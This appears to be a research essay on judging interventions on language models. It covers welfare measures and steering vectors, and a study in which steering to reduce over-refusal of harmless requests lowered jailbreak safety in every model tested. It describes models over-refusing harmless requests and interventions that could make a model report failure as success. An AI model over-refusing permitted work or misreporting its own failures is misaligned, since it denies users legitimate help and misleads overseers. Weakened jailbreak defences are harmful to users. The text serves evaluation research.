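Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether different measures of welfare agree in three Claude models. They asked each model what it liked to discuss, then let it explore four virtual rooms containing letters on different subjects. The models' stated preferences matched their choices fairly well, though more closely in some models than others. Their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed with its wording. Tagliabue and Dung argue that such disagreement is evidence against the measures, but not directly against the existence of welfare, because a model could have welfare without being able to report it.

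*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) describes two vectors that each change several such measures at once. Han and colleagues rewarded and punished models in a maze designed to carry no emotional meaning, then built one vector from rewarded attempts and the other from punished ones. On unrelated tasks, steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked on models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have drawn on a representation that already existed. Han and colleagues do not claim that the models experience anything.

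An intervention that raises a model's functional welfare should change its self-reports and other behaviors together, as several measures did with the Center for AI Safety's optimized images. If only the self-reports improve, the model may have stopped reporting a problem it still has.

But even a coherent change could be harmful. Han and colleagues interpret their direction as the model's estimate of how well it is doing relative to its goals, and the direction also separates right from wrong answers on mathematics questions. Pushing a failing model toward the "success" end might improve every measure by making the model represent its failure as success.

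Suppose a model is on average 80% confident in its right answers and 40% confident in its wrong ones, and an intervention raises these figures to 92% and 88%. The model may also sound happier and refuse less, but the difference that lets it notice its mistakes has fallen from 40 points to 4. An average over all answers would show only that confidence rose, so the reviewer has to compare right answers with wrong ones.

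A good intervention would reduce excessive reactions to failure without affecting the model's ability to detect it. Some reactions are clearly excessive, such as refusing a harmless request after an unrelated mistake. Others, such as lower confidence after a failure, are harder to judge because they may be reasonable. Even if functional welfare consists of these behaviors, an intervention that improves all of them has succeeded only if recognizing failure is one of them.

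Training on documents that present failure as manageable might meet both conditions, since it doesn't act directly on the welfare direction. Researchers could test this by steering a document-trained model and an untrained copy with the punishment vector, then comparing their mood, confidence, refusals and ability to detect their own errors. They should also check that the vector moves both models equally far along the welfare direction, because training may have changed how the model responds to it.

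### Side effects that ordinary checks miss

Checks for side effects can also be too easy to pass. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering that reduces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked whether the steered model kept its general abilities, whether it still refused harmful requests, and whether it still refused them after they added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around safety training.

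One of the five methods, partial orthogonalization, is designed to protect justified refusals. It finds a direction for mistaken refusals, removes the part that overlaps with the direction for justified ones, and erases what remains from the model's activations. The table shows the score without steering and how much this method changes it. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that a separate model assigns.

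| Model | Harmless requests accepted | General knowledge | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0.84, +0.09 | 0.55, −0.01 | 0.97, −0.03 | 0.55, −0.25 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.84, +0.07 | 0.62, −0.02 | 0.88, +0.05 | 0.60, −0.12 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.68, +0.28 | 0.49, +0.02 | 0.95, +0.01 | 0.92, −0.09 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.63, +0.09 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.92, +0.04 | 0.60, −0.10 |

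The first three columns suggest a successful and fairly precise intervention, but safety against jailbreaks fell in every model. The other four methods also reduced it, even though Goyal and Daumé had adapted them to preserve justified refusals. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, the drop ranged from 0.05 to 0.30.

One possible explanation is that the models refuse plain harmful requests by a wide margin. Steering could reduce that margin on every request but change the outcome only where a jailbreak had already made it small. If so, measuring the probability of refusal would reveal the problem earlier than measuring the rate of refusal. In any case, the reviewer should test related behaviors under difficult conditions.

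A check also becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose the intervention. Raj chose steering strengths that appeared to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on each of three general benchmarks. On new questions from the same benchmarks, only 44 of 55 settings still met that standard. On a mathematics test that had not been used to choose the strengths, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

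### What to disclose

A report on an intervention should give readers enough information to repeat these judgments:

- The exact claim, such as "admits uncertainty in conversation" rather than "is uncertain".
- Every readout the developers tried, including those that failed, and whether they used it for training, selection or testing only.
- Each readout's values before and after the intervention and in the natural case, with transfer ratios and their error bars.
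- The number and type of random controls, and the range of their effects.
- The strength of the intervention relative to the model's activations or weights, how many settings the developers tried, and how they chose among them.
- How many questions and independent training runs the results cover.
- Which behaviors should have stayed the same, and how they held up under difficult conditions.
- How graders scored free text, how well they agreed with people, and which replies the developers excluded.
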